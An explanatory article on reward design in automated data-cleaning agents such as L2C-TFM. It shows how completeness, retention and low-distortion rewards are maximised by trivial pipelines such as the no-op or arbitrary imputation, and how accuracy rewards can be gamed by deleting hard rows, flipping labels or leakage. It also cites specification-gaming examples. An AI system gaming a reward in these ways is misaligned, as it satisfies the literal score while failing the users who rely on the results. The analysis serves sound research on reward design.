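# Why rewards that ignore downstream performance lead to trivial actions in automated data preparation

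## What does an automated data-preparation agent do, and what is it rewarded for?

Automated data preparation uses software to choose the operations that turn a raw table into one a prediction model can learn from. Real tables have missing entries, duplicate rows and impossible values, and how one fault is fixed affects how the next should be. An automated system therefore tries ordered sequences of operations, called pipelines, scores each with a number called the reward, and keeps the pipeline with the highest reward. A model then uses the prepared table for the downstream task, which is the prediction the table was prepared for, such as telling ill patients from healthy ones.

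Some data-preparation systems train a model on the prepared table and use its accuracy as the reward. Others compute the reward from the table alone, for instance from how many cells have a value, how many rows survive or how little the columns have changed. Such a system can reach the top score by filling every gap with an arbitrary number, or by doing nothing, without improving the downstream model. *Prior-Aligned Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models* (Berti-Equille, 2026) compared seven rewards on the same ten datasets and reported that three of them led to degenerate choices like these. Its system, L2C-TFM (L2C2 in the first version), cleans small tables for a pretrained prediction model called TabPFN v2.

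### What the operations do to a table

Take six patients, with age and resting pulse as the inputs and a diagnosis as the label to predict.

| Patient | Age | Pulse | Ill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | no |
| B | 50 | 70 | no |
| C | 70 | 80 | yes |
| D | 70 | 80 | yes |
| E | 60 | missing | yes |
| F | 60 | 700 | no |

Row D repeats row C, row E is missing its pulse value, and someone typed an extra zero in row F's pulse. Deduplication drops D. Outlier removal drops rows containing values far from the rest of their column. The interquartile-range rule finds the range that holds the middle half of the pulses, here 70 to 80, and rejects values more than 1.5 times that range's width beyond either end. It therefore accepts pulses from 55 to 95 and drops F. A common alternative rejects values more than three standard deviations from the mean, but it would miss F's pulse of 700 because none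 of five values can be more than two standard deviations from their mean. Imputation fills E's gap with the column's mean or median, or with an average over the rows most similar to E (KNN imputation). Scaling puts the columns on a common range. Min-max scaling, for example, maps the lowest pulse to 0 and the highest to 1.

That order gives a sensible result. With D and F gone, the remaining pulses average 70, so E gets 70. If imputation comes first, the mean includes the repeat and the typo, and E gets 198. This value also widens the column's spread, which raises the outlier rule's upper limit to about 312. The rule still removes F, but E keeps a pulse of 198 that looks like a real measurement. KNN imputation could do worse, since F is the patient closest to E in age. If scaling comes first, the 700 compresses the four plausible pulses into the range from 0 to 0.03, where they stay after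 F is removed. *DiffPrep* (2023), a paper on searching for pipelines, also notes that removing outliers before scaling changes the minimum and maximum that the scaler uses.

Published advice conflicts on the right order for these steps. *AegisTS* (2026), a cleaning system for time series, fills in missing values before it allows any other action, on the grounds that outlier detection makes mistakes on incomplete data. *Machine Learning for Missing Value Imputation* (2024), a review, advises dealing with outliers before imputing, because they make the imputed values unreliable, as they did for E. The review also favours standardising before imputing, though it notes that this is debated. In *Reinforcement Learning for Data Preparation with Active Reward Learning*, Berti-Equille (2019) scored normalisation before imputation at −1 and normalisation after imputation at +1. No fixed order is generally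 accepted, so it is reasonable to search for one for each dataset.

### Choosing the order by reinforcement learning

L2C-TFM's basic set has seven operations: three imputers (mean, median and KNN with five neighbours), two outlier removers and two scalers. A larger set, used in some of the experiments, adds deduplication. With at most one operation from each family, the basic seven form 112 ordered pipelines: 72 with three steps, 32 with two, 7 with one, and the empty pipeline, or no-op, which leaves the data unchanged. A computer can score all 112, but the count grows quickly, to 834 when the operations have a choice of settings, and an exhaustive search produces nothing that can be reused on the next table.

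Reinforcement learning lets an agent reuse experience. The agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to raise the total reward. In L2C-TFM the state is a list of nine numbers, none of which measures how well a model predicts. Six describe the table: the share of missing cells, the drift from the starting data, the skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) of the columns, the class balance, and the share of rows still present. The other three are yes-or-no flags for whether the agent has already imputed missing values, removed outliers or scaled the data.

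Each action applies one operation, and the same operation on the same table always gives the same result. The reward function then scores the new table, with the score clipped between −1 and 1. An episode lasts six steps, then the agent starts again from the original dirty table. A reward counts for 1% less with each step of delay, so the agent gains little by earning it sooner. The agent learns through PPO, a standard algorithm that changes its policy in small increments.

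Choosing a family a second time brings a penalty and leaves the table unchanged, so at most three of the six steps can clean anything. Three steps worth at most 1 each cannot total more than 3, yet the paper reports episode returns of 3.4 to 4.9, so the code presumably gives rewards on steps where the printed algorithm does not. The agent also has no action for stopping or doing nothing. The no-op is available only in a search that enumerates the pipelines, which is how Berti-Equille compared the seven rewards. That search involves no learning, so if a degenerate pipeline wins, the reward is the cause.

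### The goal and how to measure it

The true goal is downstream performance, meaning how well a model trained on the prepared data predicts rows that were not used to train it or to choose the pipeline. These rows must be separate because a model can memorise rows it has seen, and a search over many pipelines will find some that suit the scoring rows by luck. L2C-TFM trains on 60% of each dataset, scores pipelines on 20%, and keeps the other 20% for the final test. The pipeline must also not delete any held-out rows. In a cost-prediction example, *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) drops extreme costs from the training data but never at prediction time, because they are hard to predict and deleting them would make the model look more accurate than it is.

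L2C-TFM's pipelines end with a model called TabPFN v2. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained it once, on around 100 million synthetic tables, in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. Unlike most models, it does not adjust its parameters to each new dataset. It reads the labelled training rows as context alongside the unlabelled ones and predicts the missing labels in a single pass, much as a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. It suits tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns.

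TabPFN v2 was trained on synthetic tables with missing values, so it accepts missing values as they are. It also rescales the columns itself. Because it can make predictions from a dirty table, the no-op, which leaves the table unchanged, is a serious option. Later versions are *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), which handles up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, *TabPFN-3* (2026) and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Results for v2 may not apply to them.

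L2C-TFM reports three main measures of performance. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, which can mislead when one class is rare. If 10 of 100 patients are ill, a model that predicts "healthy" for everyone has an accuracy of 0.90. Macro-F1 reveals this problem by giving each class equal weight. It averages the classes' F1 scores, each of which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted members that are real) and recall (the share of real members that the model found). The model in this example scores 0.95 for the healthy class and 0 for the ill one, so its macro-F1 is 0.47. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by the model's stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so lower is better. If the same model gives 99% confidence for every patient and is right for 90%, its ECE is 0.09.

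To produce dirty data of a known kind, Berti-Equille mostly blanks out 15% of the cells completely at random, so every cell is equally likely to be removed, regardless of its value or the rest of its row. Random gaps are easier to reason about, but they are a mild test because real gaps often follow a pattern. For example, if nurses skip the pulse reading for the sickest patients, the gap carries information about the diagnosis, and filling it in destroys some of that information.

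### Why designers use structural rewards

No reward may use the final test rows, so every reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of the true goal. A performance-based reward is fairly close to that goal because it scores a model on other rows of the same dataset. A structural reward uses neither labels nor a model. It usually combines completeness (the share of cells that are not missing), retention (the share of the original rows that remain) and distortion, or drift (how far the distributions have moved from a reference).

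Each ingredient addresses a real problem. Retention, for example, discourages dropping every row with a missing value. If 15% of cells were blanked at random in a dataset of 270 patients and 13 columns, only about 33 complete rows would remain. But none of the ingredients measures whether a repair is good. In the six-patient table, filling in E's missing pulse raises completeness from 11/12 to 1 whether the value is 70, 198 or 0. Removing D and F lowers retention to 4/6, even though one is a repeat and the other has an impossible pulse.

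Distortion has the same weakness. L2C-TFM measures it mainly by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into another. For two columns of equal length, this is the average gap between their values after both are sorted. The recorded pulses are 60, 70, 80, 80 and 700. Correcting the typo 700 to 70 gives 60, 70, 70, 80 and 80. The gaps are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 620, so the distance is 126. L2C-TFM divides this by the standard deviation of the reference column, about 251 here, which gives 0.50. Because the reference is the uncleaned table, correcting an obvious error counts as half a standard deviation of distortion, while leaving it counts as none. The title of the 2026 paper suggests a different reference, the synthetic data on which TabPFN v2 was trained, but according to the paper, the implemented reward uses the dirty data.

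Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. A preparation agent that fills in a missing value with an arbitrary number to raise completeness exploits the same kind of loophole.

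Designers still have reasons to use structural rewards, mainly that no clean copy of the data exists. With a corrected version of the patient table, one could count how many cells a pipeline got right. This would be possible for the cells blanked out in Berti-Equille's experiments, whose original values are known, but a reward that needed those values would be useless on a real table. A structural reward also works before anyone has collected labels or settled on a downstream task.

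Computing time is the other reason for leaving downstream performance out of the reward, but the evidence for it is mixed. Berti-Equille puts one TabPFN v2 call on 512 rows at about 0.3 seconds, whereas computing the nine-number state takes a few milliseconds. In a timing table later in the same paper, the TabPFN v2 part of the reward took about 20 seconds on 1,000 rows. Scoring 112 pipelines on each of ten datasets would take under six minutes at the first figure and over six hours at the second. In the same table, measuring the accuracy of a random forest (a standard ensemble of decision trees) took only 0.08 seconds, and measuring drift took 0.02. At 100,000 rows, the forest took 4.5 seconds and drift took 1.8. Computing time is therefore a good argument against calling TabPFN v2 at every step, but a fairly weak one against measuring performance at all.

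### From Learn2Clean to L2C-TFM

L2C-TFM is the third version of a project that began with *Learn2Clean* (Berti-Equille, 2019). The original chained together 18 methods of normalisation, feature selection, imputation, outlier detection, deduplication and consistency checking using Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-term reward for each state-action pair. It replaced outliers with imputed values, so it kept their rows. Version 2 of the software switched to deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. The 2026 paper adds TabPFN v2 as the downstream model and the suite of seven rewards.

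That paper describes its first reward, R1 (completeness and retention), as adapted from the original Learn2Clean. The 2019 paper contains no such reward. Its formula is

r′ = β · (Norm(q) − Norm(q′)),

where q is the quality of the model's result before a preparation step, q′ is the quality after it, and Norm rescales both to between 0 and 1. Quality means accuracy for classification, squared error for regression, and for clustering a measure of how well the clusters separate. The factor β equals −r_max when the difference is negative and +r_max when it is positive, with r_max set by the user.

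As printed, the signs cancel, so the formula rewards a loss of accuracy as much as an equal gain. With r_max at 100, a rise from 0.70 to 0.75 earns −100 × −0.05 = 5, and a fall from 0.75 to 0.70 earns 100 × 0.05 = 5. According to the accompanying text, the formula penalises a loss of quality, so this is most likely a misprint. Either way, the reward depends on how the model's result changes and has no term for completeness or retention. The second 2019 paper adds scores for a valid order of steps and for agreement with a human user's suggestions, but it has no term for either. The Learn2Clean documentation also describes the aim as maximising the quality of the model's result.

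The 2019 Learn2Clean results show that doing nothing can be a legitimate choice. For one clustering task on data about Google Play users, Learn2Clean selected the empty pipeline, which scored 0.965 and tied for the best result of any method tested. On a house-price dataset, however, the classifiers could not run until the missing values had been handled. A reward is trivial only if the same pipeline maximises it on every dataset, and Learn2Clean's reward led to different pipelines in different cases.

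For ordinary linear regression on house prices, the paper reports a squared error of 2.2 × 10⁻²⁵, compared with 0.176 after a human expert prepared the data. An error that small is at the level of rounding, and real house prices are not that predictable. My best guess is that the price leaked into the inputs.

The 2026 paper contradicts its own attribution of R1, the completeness-and-retention reward, to the original Learn2Clean. Its related-work survey says the original system used "a downstream ML accuracy reward", which matches the 2019 formula. R1 may come from later code, or the attribution may be a mistake. Either way, if R1 leads to degenerate choices, that is not evidence that the 2019 system made them, because that system optimised a different reward.

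## Which actions maximise rewards for completeness, retention and low distortion?

R1, the reward for completeness and retention, multiplies two numbers:

R1 = (1 − missing cells / total cells) × √(rows kept / original rows).

The bracket gives completeness, and the fraction under the square root gives retention. The root reduces the penalty for deleting rows, so deleting half of them gives a factor of 0.71 instead of 0.50. Berti-Equille intends this as tolerance for moderate outlier removal. Neither factor can exceed 1, so a pipeline scores 1 exactly when it leaves no cell empty and deletes no row. The score does not depend on which values fill the cells.

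Mean, median and KNN imputation all meet both conditions, as does writing a zero in every gap. Scaling the columns before or after makes no difference. Of the 112 pipelines in L2C-TFM's basic set, 15 contain an imputer and no outlier remover (the three imputers alone, and twelve combinations of an imputer with a scaler). All 15 score exactly 1 on any table that has at least one value in each column. Pipelines with an outlier remover also score 1 whenever the remover deletes nothing.

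A search that keeps the highest-scoring pipeline must then break the tie. Most programs keep the first pipeline to reach the maximum, so the choice of imputer depends on the order in which the operations were listed.

### A table with ten rows

For example, a table might have 10 rows and 4 columns, with 6 of its 40 cells missing, spread over five rows.

| Pipeline | Completeness | Retention | R1 (completeness and retention) |
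|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 34/40 = 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Any imputation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the row with two gaps | 32/36 = 0.89 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| Delete all five incomplete rows | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Here, deleting the incomplete rows is worse than doing nothing, but that depends on how the gaps cluster. Deleting every incomplete row brings completeness to 1, so the score is the square root of retention, while the no-op scores the original completeness. Deletion therefore wins when

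√retention > completeness, or retention > completeness².

In the example, deletion has to keep at least eight of the ten rows to beat the no-op, because 0.85² is 0.7225. If the six missing values were in two rows, deletion would score √0.8 ≈ 0.89 and beat the no-op. If they were in three rows, it would score √0.7 ≈ 0.84, slightly less than the no-op.

The condition almost never holds when gaps are scattered completely at random. Suppose a share m of the cells is missing and the table has p columns. The no-op scores 1 − m. A row is complete with probability (1 − m)^p, so deletion scores higher only if (1 − m)^p > (1 − m)², which requires p < 2. Deletion therefore scores lower on a large table with three or more columns. With 13 columns and 15% of cells missing, it scores about 0.35, against 0.85 for the no-op. Real gaps often cluster, and deletion can then score higher. For instance, when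 a patient misses an appointment, every measurement from that day is absent.

Any single imputer, applied alone, maximises R1 (completeness and retention) on every dataset, which makes this reward trivial. In the first version of the L2C-TFM paper, Berti-Equille mentions row deletion as an example of a degenerate strategy, but deletion cannot be optimal under R1 when an imputer is available, because losing even one row takes the score below 1. The basic set also has no operation that drops rows for being incomplete.

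### Different repairs with the same score

Suppose a column has four values, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four gaps. The mean of the values is 2.5 and their variance (average squared distance from the mean) is 1.25. Filling the gaps with 2.5 halves the variance to 0.625, because it doubles the number of values without adding to the total squared distance. Filling them with zeros raises the variance to 2.19, and filling them with 1,000 raises the mean above 500. If the rest of the table is complete, R1 (completeness and retention) is 1 in all three cases.

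Filling a share m of a column with its mean multiplies the variance by 1 − m. *Ad-hoc solutions*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data, uses the example of daily ozone measurements, 24% of which are missing. Mean imputation lowers their standard deviation from 33 to 28.7, close to the 28.8 the rule predicts (33 × √0.76). It also weakens the correlation between ozone and solar radiation from 0.35 to 0.30. Regression imputation, which predicts the missing ozone values from solar radiation, inflates the correlation to 0.39 because the filled values all lie on a straight line. Both methods fill every gap and keep every row, so they earn the same reward for completeness and retention.

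The reward also doesn't reflect whether deletion does harm. According to the same textbook, dropping incomplete rows shrinks the sample but gives unbiased means, variances and regression weights if the gaps are completely random. If they are not, deletion can severely bias all of these. For the ten-row table, deletion scores 0.71 in both cases.

Distorting a column does not always hurt prediction. Filling missing cells with a single value can even help a decision tree, because the resulting spike marks which cells were missing, and that may be informative. The best way to fill them therefore depends on the downstream model and on why the values are missing, but a reward computed from counts of cells and rows does not account for either.

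### Penalising distortion

The spike that mean imputation leaves has long been a reason to measure distortion as well as completeness. In *Statistical Distortion*, Dasu and Loh (2012) pointed out that filling every gap with a constant such as the mean removes all the missing-value faults but changes the shape of the data. They introduced the concept of statistical distortion and proposed judging a cleaning strategy jointly by how many faults it removes, how much it distorts the data and what it costs.

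In an experiment on monitoring data from cell-tower antennas, researchers cleaned all, half, a fifth or none of the series. When they cleaned none, distortion was zero, and so was the improvement in faults, apart from a small sampling artefact. A plot of the two measures puts this no-op at the origin, so its lack of improvement is visible. R6, the low-distortion reward in L2C-TFM, measures only distortion. It is 1 minus a weighted sum of five distances between the prepared table and the uncleaned one.

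| Distance | Weight | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.30 | How far values move on average, in standard deviations of the column |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.25 | The column's histograms before and after, each with 50 bins |
| Correlation shift | 0.20 | The two correlation matrices, by the root of the summed squared differences |
| Variance shift | 0.15 | The logarithm of new variance over old, ignoring the sign, averaged over columns |
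| Skewness shift | 0.10 | Average skewness before and after, relative to 1 plus the old skewness |

The weights are positive and sum to 1, and no distance is negative, so the reward cannot exceed 1. The no-op leaves the table unchanged, so the Wasserstein distance, the divergence between histograms, and the differences in correlation and skewness are all zero. The ratio of new to old variance is 1, so its logarithm is zero too. The weighted sum is therefore zero, and the no-op scores exactly 1. This holds whatever the table contains, so the no-op reaches the maximum on every dataset. In the seven-reward experiment, the search chose the no-op on all ten datasets.

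Berti-Equille states that each of the five distances lies between 0 and 1. As printed, the correlation and variance shifts can exceed 1, so the code presumably caps or rescales them. The proof holds with or without this adjustment because a distance of zero stays zero.

Other actions can tie with the no-op for the highest reward. An outlier remover that finds no outliers leaves the table unchanged and also scores 1. Deduplication scores 1 on a table in which every row appears exactly twice, because halving such a table changes none of its distributions. The reward has no retention term, so deleting a random half of a large table would lower it very little.

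A more troubling tie appears in the column with four gaps, where a program can copy the observed values 1, 2, 3 and 4 into the gaps in any order without changing the column's distribution. Four of the five distances are then zero, and only the correlation shift, which has a weight of 0.20, can vary with the order. In a table with a single column, that distance is also zero, so the arbitrary copies score 1. Mean imputation scores 0.68 by the printed formulas (with base-2 logarithms in the divergence).

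*Imputing Missing Data in Longitudinal Life-Logging Athlete Data* (2026) describes the same problem in time series, where a method can reproduce the distribution of the values but scramble their order. The paper therefore reports both distributional measures and measures that depend on the order.

Adding R1 (completeness and retention) to R6 (low distortion) means the no-op no longer maximises the reward, because R1 penalises the missing values that R6 does not. The best action is instead whichever filling changes the distributions least, which may not necessarily put a sensible value in any particular row. For the single column, the no-op scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, mean imputation scores 1 + 0.68 = 1.68, and the arbitrary copies score 2, the highest possible total.

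Rewarding low distortion also penalises some harmless operations. Min-max scaling a pulse column with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10 moves its values by about seven standard deviations, which exceeds the cap of five that L2C-TFM puts on the Wasserstein distance. The histograms before and after scaling don't overlap, and the variance falls sharply. But the patients keep the same order and the same relative gaps, and TabPFN v2 rescales its inputs anyway.

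Low distortion also doesn't reliably identify the more careful imputer. In Dasu and Loh's experiments, replacing bad values with the mean distorted the data less than a statistical imputation procedure did. The procedure assumed a symmetric distribution, but their data were skewed, and it sometimes filled in negative numbers for a quantity that cannot be negative. They were surprised that the simpler method did better. The ranking was informative for their data because it exposed a bad assumption, but it did not show that the mean was a good guess.

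### What should the data stay close to?

The proof for the no-op depends on using the uncleaned table as the reference for distortion, and a designer could choose another. Dasu and Loh defend measuring distortion from the original data by arguing that these data represent the real process that produced them. This is sensible when faults are few and unrelated to the values, and the uncleaned table is always available.

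The dirty data is a poor reference for measuring distortion when the faults follow a pattern. Suppose the four missing values in the column are really 5, 6, 7 and 8, because the sensor fails at high readings. Restoring them exactly moves the column's distribution by 2 units, or 1.8 standard deviations of the observed values. Filling the gaps with the mean moves it by only 0.5 units, or 0.45 standard deviations, so the exact repair counts as four times as distorting when measured against the dirty data.

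If distortion were measured from the true, complete column, the perfect repair would score best, with a distance of zero, while the no-op and mean imputation would both be 2 units away. Real tables come without this reference, but researchers can use it when they remove the values themselves. *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?* (2025) scores imputation methods by the energy distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, from the imputed data to the original complete data.

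Measuring distortion against the clean data would not always penalise the no-op. When values are missing completely at random, as in most of Berti-Equille's experiments, the observed values are a random sample of the true ones. In a large table, their distribution is already close to the clean one before any imputation, so the no-op would still score near the maximum on a purely distributional reward. Changing the reference helps mainly when the faults have shifted the distribution.

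Measuring the error cell by cell avoids that problem, because an empty cell can count as a failure, but a lower error doesn't always mean a better imputation. *Missing Data Imputation under Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) compares two imputations of the same data, and the one with the lower root mean squared error (1.57 against 1.85) visibly puts many values in the wrong place. The paper also notes that the structure an imputer preserves may not matter for the downstream task. Cell-by-cell errors also require the true missing values. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) points out that distances between distributions can be computed without them.

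Dasu and Loh lacked clean data, so they compromised by treating as ideal the antennas whose series had less than 5% each of missing values, inconsistencies and outliers. They used this set to define outliers and to supply the means used as replacement values, not to measure distortion. Measuring distortion against it would remove the guarantee that the no-op scores 1. It could also mislead, since antennas that rarely fail may carry different traffic from those that often do.

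### Distance to the model's training data

The remaining candidate is the prior, the distribution of synthetic tables that TabPFN v2 learned from. The idea is that a model should predict best on tables like those it has seen. But the prior is hard to obtain. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (Zhao, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares the generators behind several such models but leaves out TabPFN because its developers had not released the training code. Any distance to TabPFN's prior therefore has to be measured against an approximation of it.

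Closeness to the prior is also an unreliable predictor of performance. Zhao and colleagues described each table by 21 statistics and measured how well four other models' generators covered two collections of benchmark datasets. Models with better coverage tended to predict better, but most of that association came from TabICLv2, which had both the best coverage and the best predictions. The association mostly disappeared once they subtracted each model's average coverage, so there is little evidence that a model does relatively better on the datasets that most resemble its training tables.

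To remove differences between models, Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*, trained the same small network on each of eleven priors and tested it on 16 real datasets. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The network scored 0.846 when trained on one of the priors least like real tables, and 0.852 when trained on a prior much more like them. Two priors built from real data were statistically similar, but training on them gave scores of 0.844 and 0.781. Both studies compare whole priors or whole datasets, not two cleanings of one table, so they bear on L2C-TFM only indirectly. Still, they give little reason to expect that moving a table slightly closer to the prior would have a strong effect.

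A prior-based reward can also have a trivial optimum. If it compares each column separately with a target distribution, a quantile transform can score near the maximum by replacing each value with the target value of the same rank. If the target were a bell curve, for example, this one fixed operation would make every continuous column match it almost exactly, whatever the dataset. L2C-TFM's larger operation set includes a transform of this kind. The transform would move wrong values to a more typical place without correcting them.

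Berti-Equille tested how the two distances relate to the change in macro-F1, using 104 groups, each consisting of one dataset with one random seed. The correlation was −0.171 for drift from the dirty data and −0.177 for distance to the prior, so pipelines that ended further from either reference gained slightly less on average. The two distances also tended to rise together, because the available operations moved tables away from the dirty data and the prior at the same time. Controlling for the other distance shrank the correlations to −0.063 for drift and −0.116 for distance to the prior.

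This helps to explain why the no-op keeps earning the highest reward. If every available operation takes the table further from the prior, a reward for staying near the prior and a reward for staying near the dirty data both favour leaving the table unchanged. Using the prior as the reference instead of the dirty data would not prevent the collapse to the no-op unless the system also had operations that move data towards the prior. The finding also suggests that the no-op is often a reasonable choice for TabPFN v2, but a trivial reward would select it even on a table that badly needed cleaning.

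The correlations are too weak to support much more than that. Squaring them shows that each distance accounts for about 3% of the variation before the adjustment. After it, drift accounts for 0.4% and distance to the prior for 1.3%. If the 104 groups were independent observations, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.19 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the four is. The groups are probably not independent, because 104 fits 13 datasets with eight seeds each, and runs on the same dataset resemble one another.

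Removing outliers shifts the distributions, but it also deletes rows, leaving TabPFN v2 with fewer examples. Drift would therefore correlate with worse results even if only the lost rows mattered. Scaling, by contrast, produces a lot of drift with little effect on the model, which would dilute any real relationship. Separating these effects would take a comparison within each family of operations. Berti-Equille tried a reward that used distance to the prior directly, and it did worse than selecting the pipeline with the best F1.

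## Can a reward based on model performance be gamed too?

A reward based on model performance can also be gamed, because measured accuracy is a proxy for accuracy on future cases. The reward measures how well a model predicts one particular set of rows, so a pipeline can raise the score by changing those rows without improving the model.

Suppose a table has 100 labelled rows. A model predicts 80 easy rows with 95% accuracy and 20 hard rows with 50%, so it gets 76 + 10 = 86 right. If a pipeline deletes the hard rows before the system measures accuracy, the score rises from 86% to 95%. But hard cases will keep arriving after deployment, and the model will be no better at predicting them. It may be worse, since it has no hard rows to learn from.

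Whether the deletion pays depends on what else the reward counts. In L2C-TFM, R2 is accuracy alone, while three other rewards add structural terms:

R3 = 0.50 × accuracy + 0.30 × retention + 0.20 × quality − 0.10 × drift

R4 = 0.70 × accuracy + 0.20 × retention + 0.10 × quality − 0.50 × drift

R7 = 0.50 × accuracy + 0.35 × retention² + 0.15 × quality − 0.05 × drift.

Quality is 1 when the table has no missing values or duplicates, and it falls as the share of missing cells rises. R7 measures accuracy with TabPFN v2. The table below shows the four rewards with and without the deletion, assuming that the data have no missing values or duplicates and that accuracy on the easy rows stays at 95%. Drift is in standard deviations.

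| Reward | Keep all rows | Delete the hard rows |
|---|---|---|
| R2 (accuracy only) | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| R4 (accuracy with a strong drift penalty) | 0.902 | 0.925 − 0.50 × drift |
| R3 (accuracy, retention and quality) | 0.930 | 0.915 − 0.10 × drift |
| R7 (TabPFN v2 accuracy with squared retention) | 0.930 | 0.849 − 0.05 × drift |

R2 (accuracy only) is higher when the rows are deleted. R4 (strong drift penalty) is also higher with deletion if drift stays below 0.023/0.50 = 0.046. R3 (accuracy, retention and quality) and R7 (TabPFN v2 accuracy) are higher when the rows are kept, whatever the drift, because the lost retention lowers the reward more than the extra accuracy raises it. Structural terms are useful here, even though they lead to trivial actions when they make up the whole reward.

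The drift penalty in R4 works best against deleting rows that look unusual. Deleting the hard rows, if they make up a fifth of the data, moves a column's mean by a fifth of the gap between the hard and easy rows' means, and the Wasserstein distance is at least as large as that shift. Drift can therefore stay below 0.046 only if the two groups' means differ by less than about 0.23 standard deviations, averaged over the columns. Deleting rows with extreme values would usually exceed that limit, but deleting borderline cases might not, because they lie between the classes and often have ordinary values.

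Retention terms also leave some room for gaming by deletion. Deleting a share d of the rows raises accuracy by d × g, where g is the gap in accuracy between the rows kept and the rows deleted. Under R3, this adds 0.50 × d × g to the reward and subtracts 0.30 × d for lost retention, so deletion raises the reward when g exceeds 0.6 and drift is small. In a two-class problem, rows predicted at chance level can't produce such a gap, but members of a rare class can. If the model were right on only 10% of the 20 hard rows, deleting them would raise the R3 reward at any drift below 0.25. R7's squared retention is much stricter. Even if the model got every deleted row wrong and every other row right, deletion would raise the reward only if it removed more than 57% of the table.

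A designer could instead set a retention floor, which rules out any pipeline that keeps fewer than, say, 95% of the rows. This limits the exploit but doesn't eliminate it. Deleting five of the hard rows at random would still raise the expected accuracy from 86% to about 88%, and deleting five that the model gets wrong would raise it to 91%. A floor can also block a good pipeline when more than 5% of the rows are duplicates or nonsense.

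### Keeping the evaluation rows fixed

A more direct remedy is to set aside raw rows for scoring and never let the pipeline delete them. If the 100 rows in the example were such a set, deleting hard rows from the training data would leave accuracy at 86% unless the deletion changed the model. A useless deletion would then leave R2 (accuracy only) unchanged, but deleting misleading training rows would still raise it if the model improved.

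L2C-TFM's reward, as printed, lacks this protection. In *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models*, the revised version of the 2026 paper, R2 and R7 measure accuracy on the cleaned table. The training loop transforms the entire dataset before computing the reward, so the outlier remover can delete rows that would otherwise lower the pipeline's score. Berti-Equille warns that a pipeline may score well only because it kept the easy examples.

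The revised evaluation keeps its final test rows (the outer test set) out of the search. This protects the reported results but may not protect the choice of pipeline, because the protocol description leaves unclear whether the outlier remover also filters the inner validation rows that guide the search.

On the blood-transfusion dataset, both R2 (accuracy only) and R3 (accuracy, retention and quality) selected pipelines that began by removing outliers. By the arithmetic above, R3 should do so only if the model predicted the deleted rows far worse than the rest, if it improved on the remaining rows, or if the quality or drift term changed in the pipeline's favour. An improvement on the remaining rows could be a real benefit, but dropping badly predicted rows could be the exploit. Scoring both pipelines on the same raw rows would help distinguish the two.

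Evaluation rows can stay fixed even if some of their cells change. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Khan and colleagues (2024) filled in missing values in the test rows because a deployed system cannot refuse to predict for everyone with an incomplete record. They also replaced outlying values in those rows, but they never changed the test labels. Changing labels would be an easy way to game the reward. In the 100-row example, a cleaner that flipped every label the model disagreed with would raise accuracy from 86% to 100% without changing any prediction.

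Fixed test rows can still contain wrong labels, so that a correct prediction is scored as an error. They may also come from an unrepresentative period or hospital. A person can correct faulty test labels by checking them against an outside source, as long as the check doesn't depend on which pipeline benefits.

### Leakage from test rows to training rows

Even a fixed test set gives an inflated score if information about its answers reaches the model. This is called leakage, and data preparation can cause it in several ways. In the six-patient table, rows C and D are identical. If C is in the training data and D is in the test data, a model can get D right by repeating C's label, so its success on D is little evidence of how it would handle a new patient.

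Deduplicating before the split solves the problem for exact copies, but not for two visits by the same patient. Those require splitting by patient, so that all of a patient's rows are on the same side. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found samples from a shared source to be among the most common forms of leakage.

Imputation and scaling can leak information too. If a system computes a column's mean before splitting the table, the test rows influence the values it writes into the training rows. The effect is usually small for a mean over many rows, but it can be serious for KNN imputation if the label is one of the columns used to find similar rows, because the filled value then contains information about the label.

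The standard remedy is to split the data first, fit every operation on only the training rows, and then apply it to the test rows. As printed, L2C-TFM's training loop does not follow this order because it transforms the whole dataset. The revised protocol refits the selected pipeline on the outer training rows before the final test.

Separating the training and test rows does not remove a leak that is in the columns. If the inputs in the 2019 Learn2Clean paper included the house price, for example, the test rows contained it too, and even a perfectly separated test set would still have given an excellent score. To find such a leak, someone has to check which columns will be available when the model makes a real prediction.

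### Searching until something scores well

Repeated search can inflate a score even without leakage or deleted rows. The hepatitis dataset has 155 patients, so L2C-TFM's 20% validation share is only 31 rows. Suppose all 112 basic pipelines had a true accuracy of 84% and made independent errors. The chance that at least one would get 30 or more of the 31 rows right is about 97%. The search would then report a validation accuracy of about 97% or higher for a pipeline whose true accuracy is 84%. Real pipelines make many of the same errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but the reported score would still be too high.

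In this example, the inflated score does not affect the choice, because all the pipelines are equally good. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) distinguish inflated scores from worse choices in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. Meta-overfitting is the gap between a setting's validation error and its true error. Overtuning occurs when the search moves to a setting with lower validation error but higher true error than one it had already selected. They study hyperparameters, the settings of learning algorithms, but a search over cleaning pipelines has the same structure.

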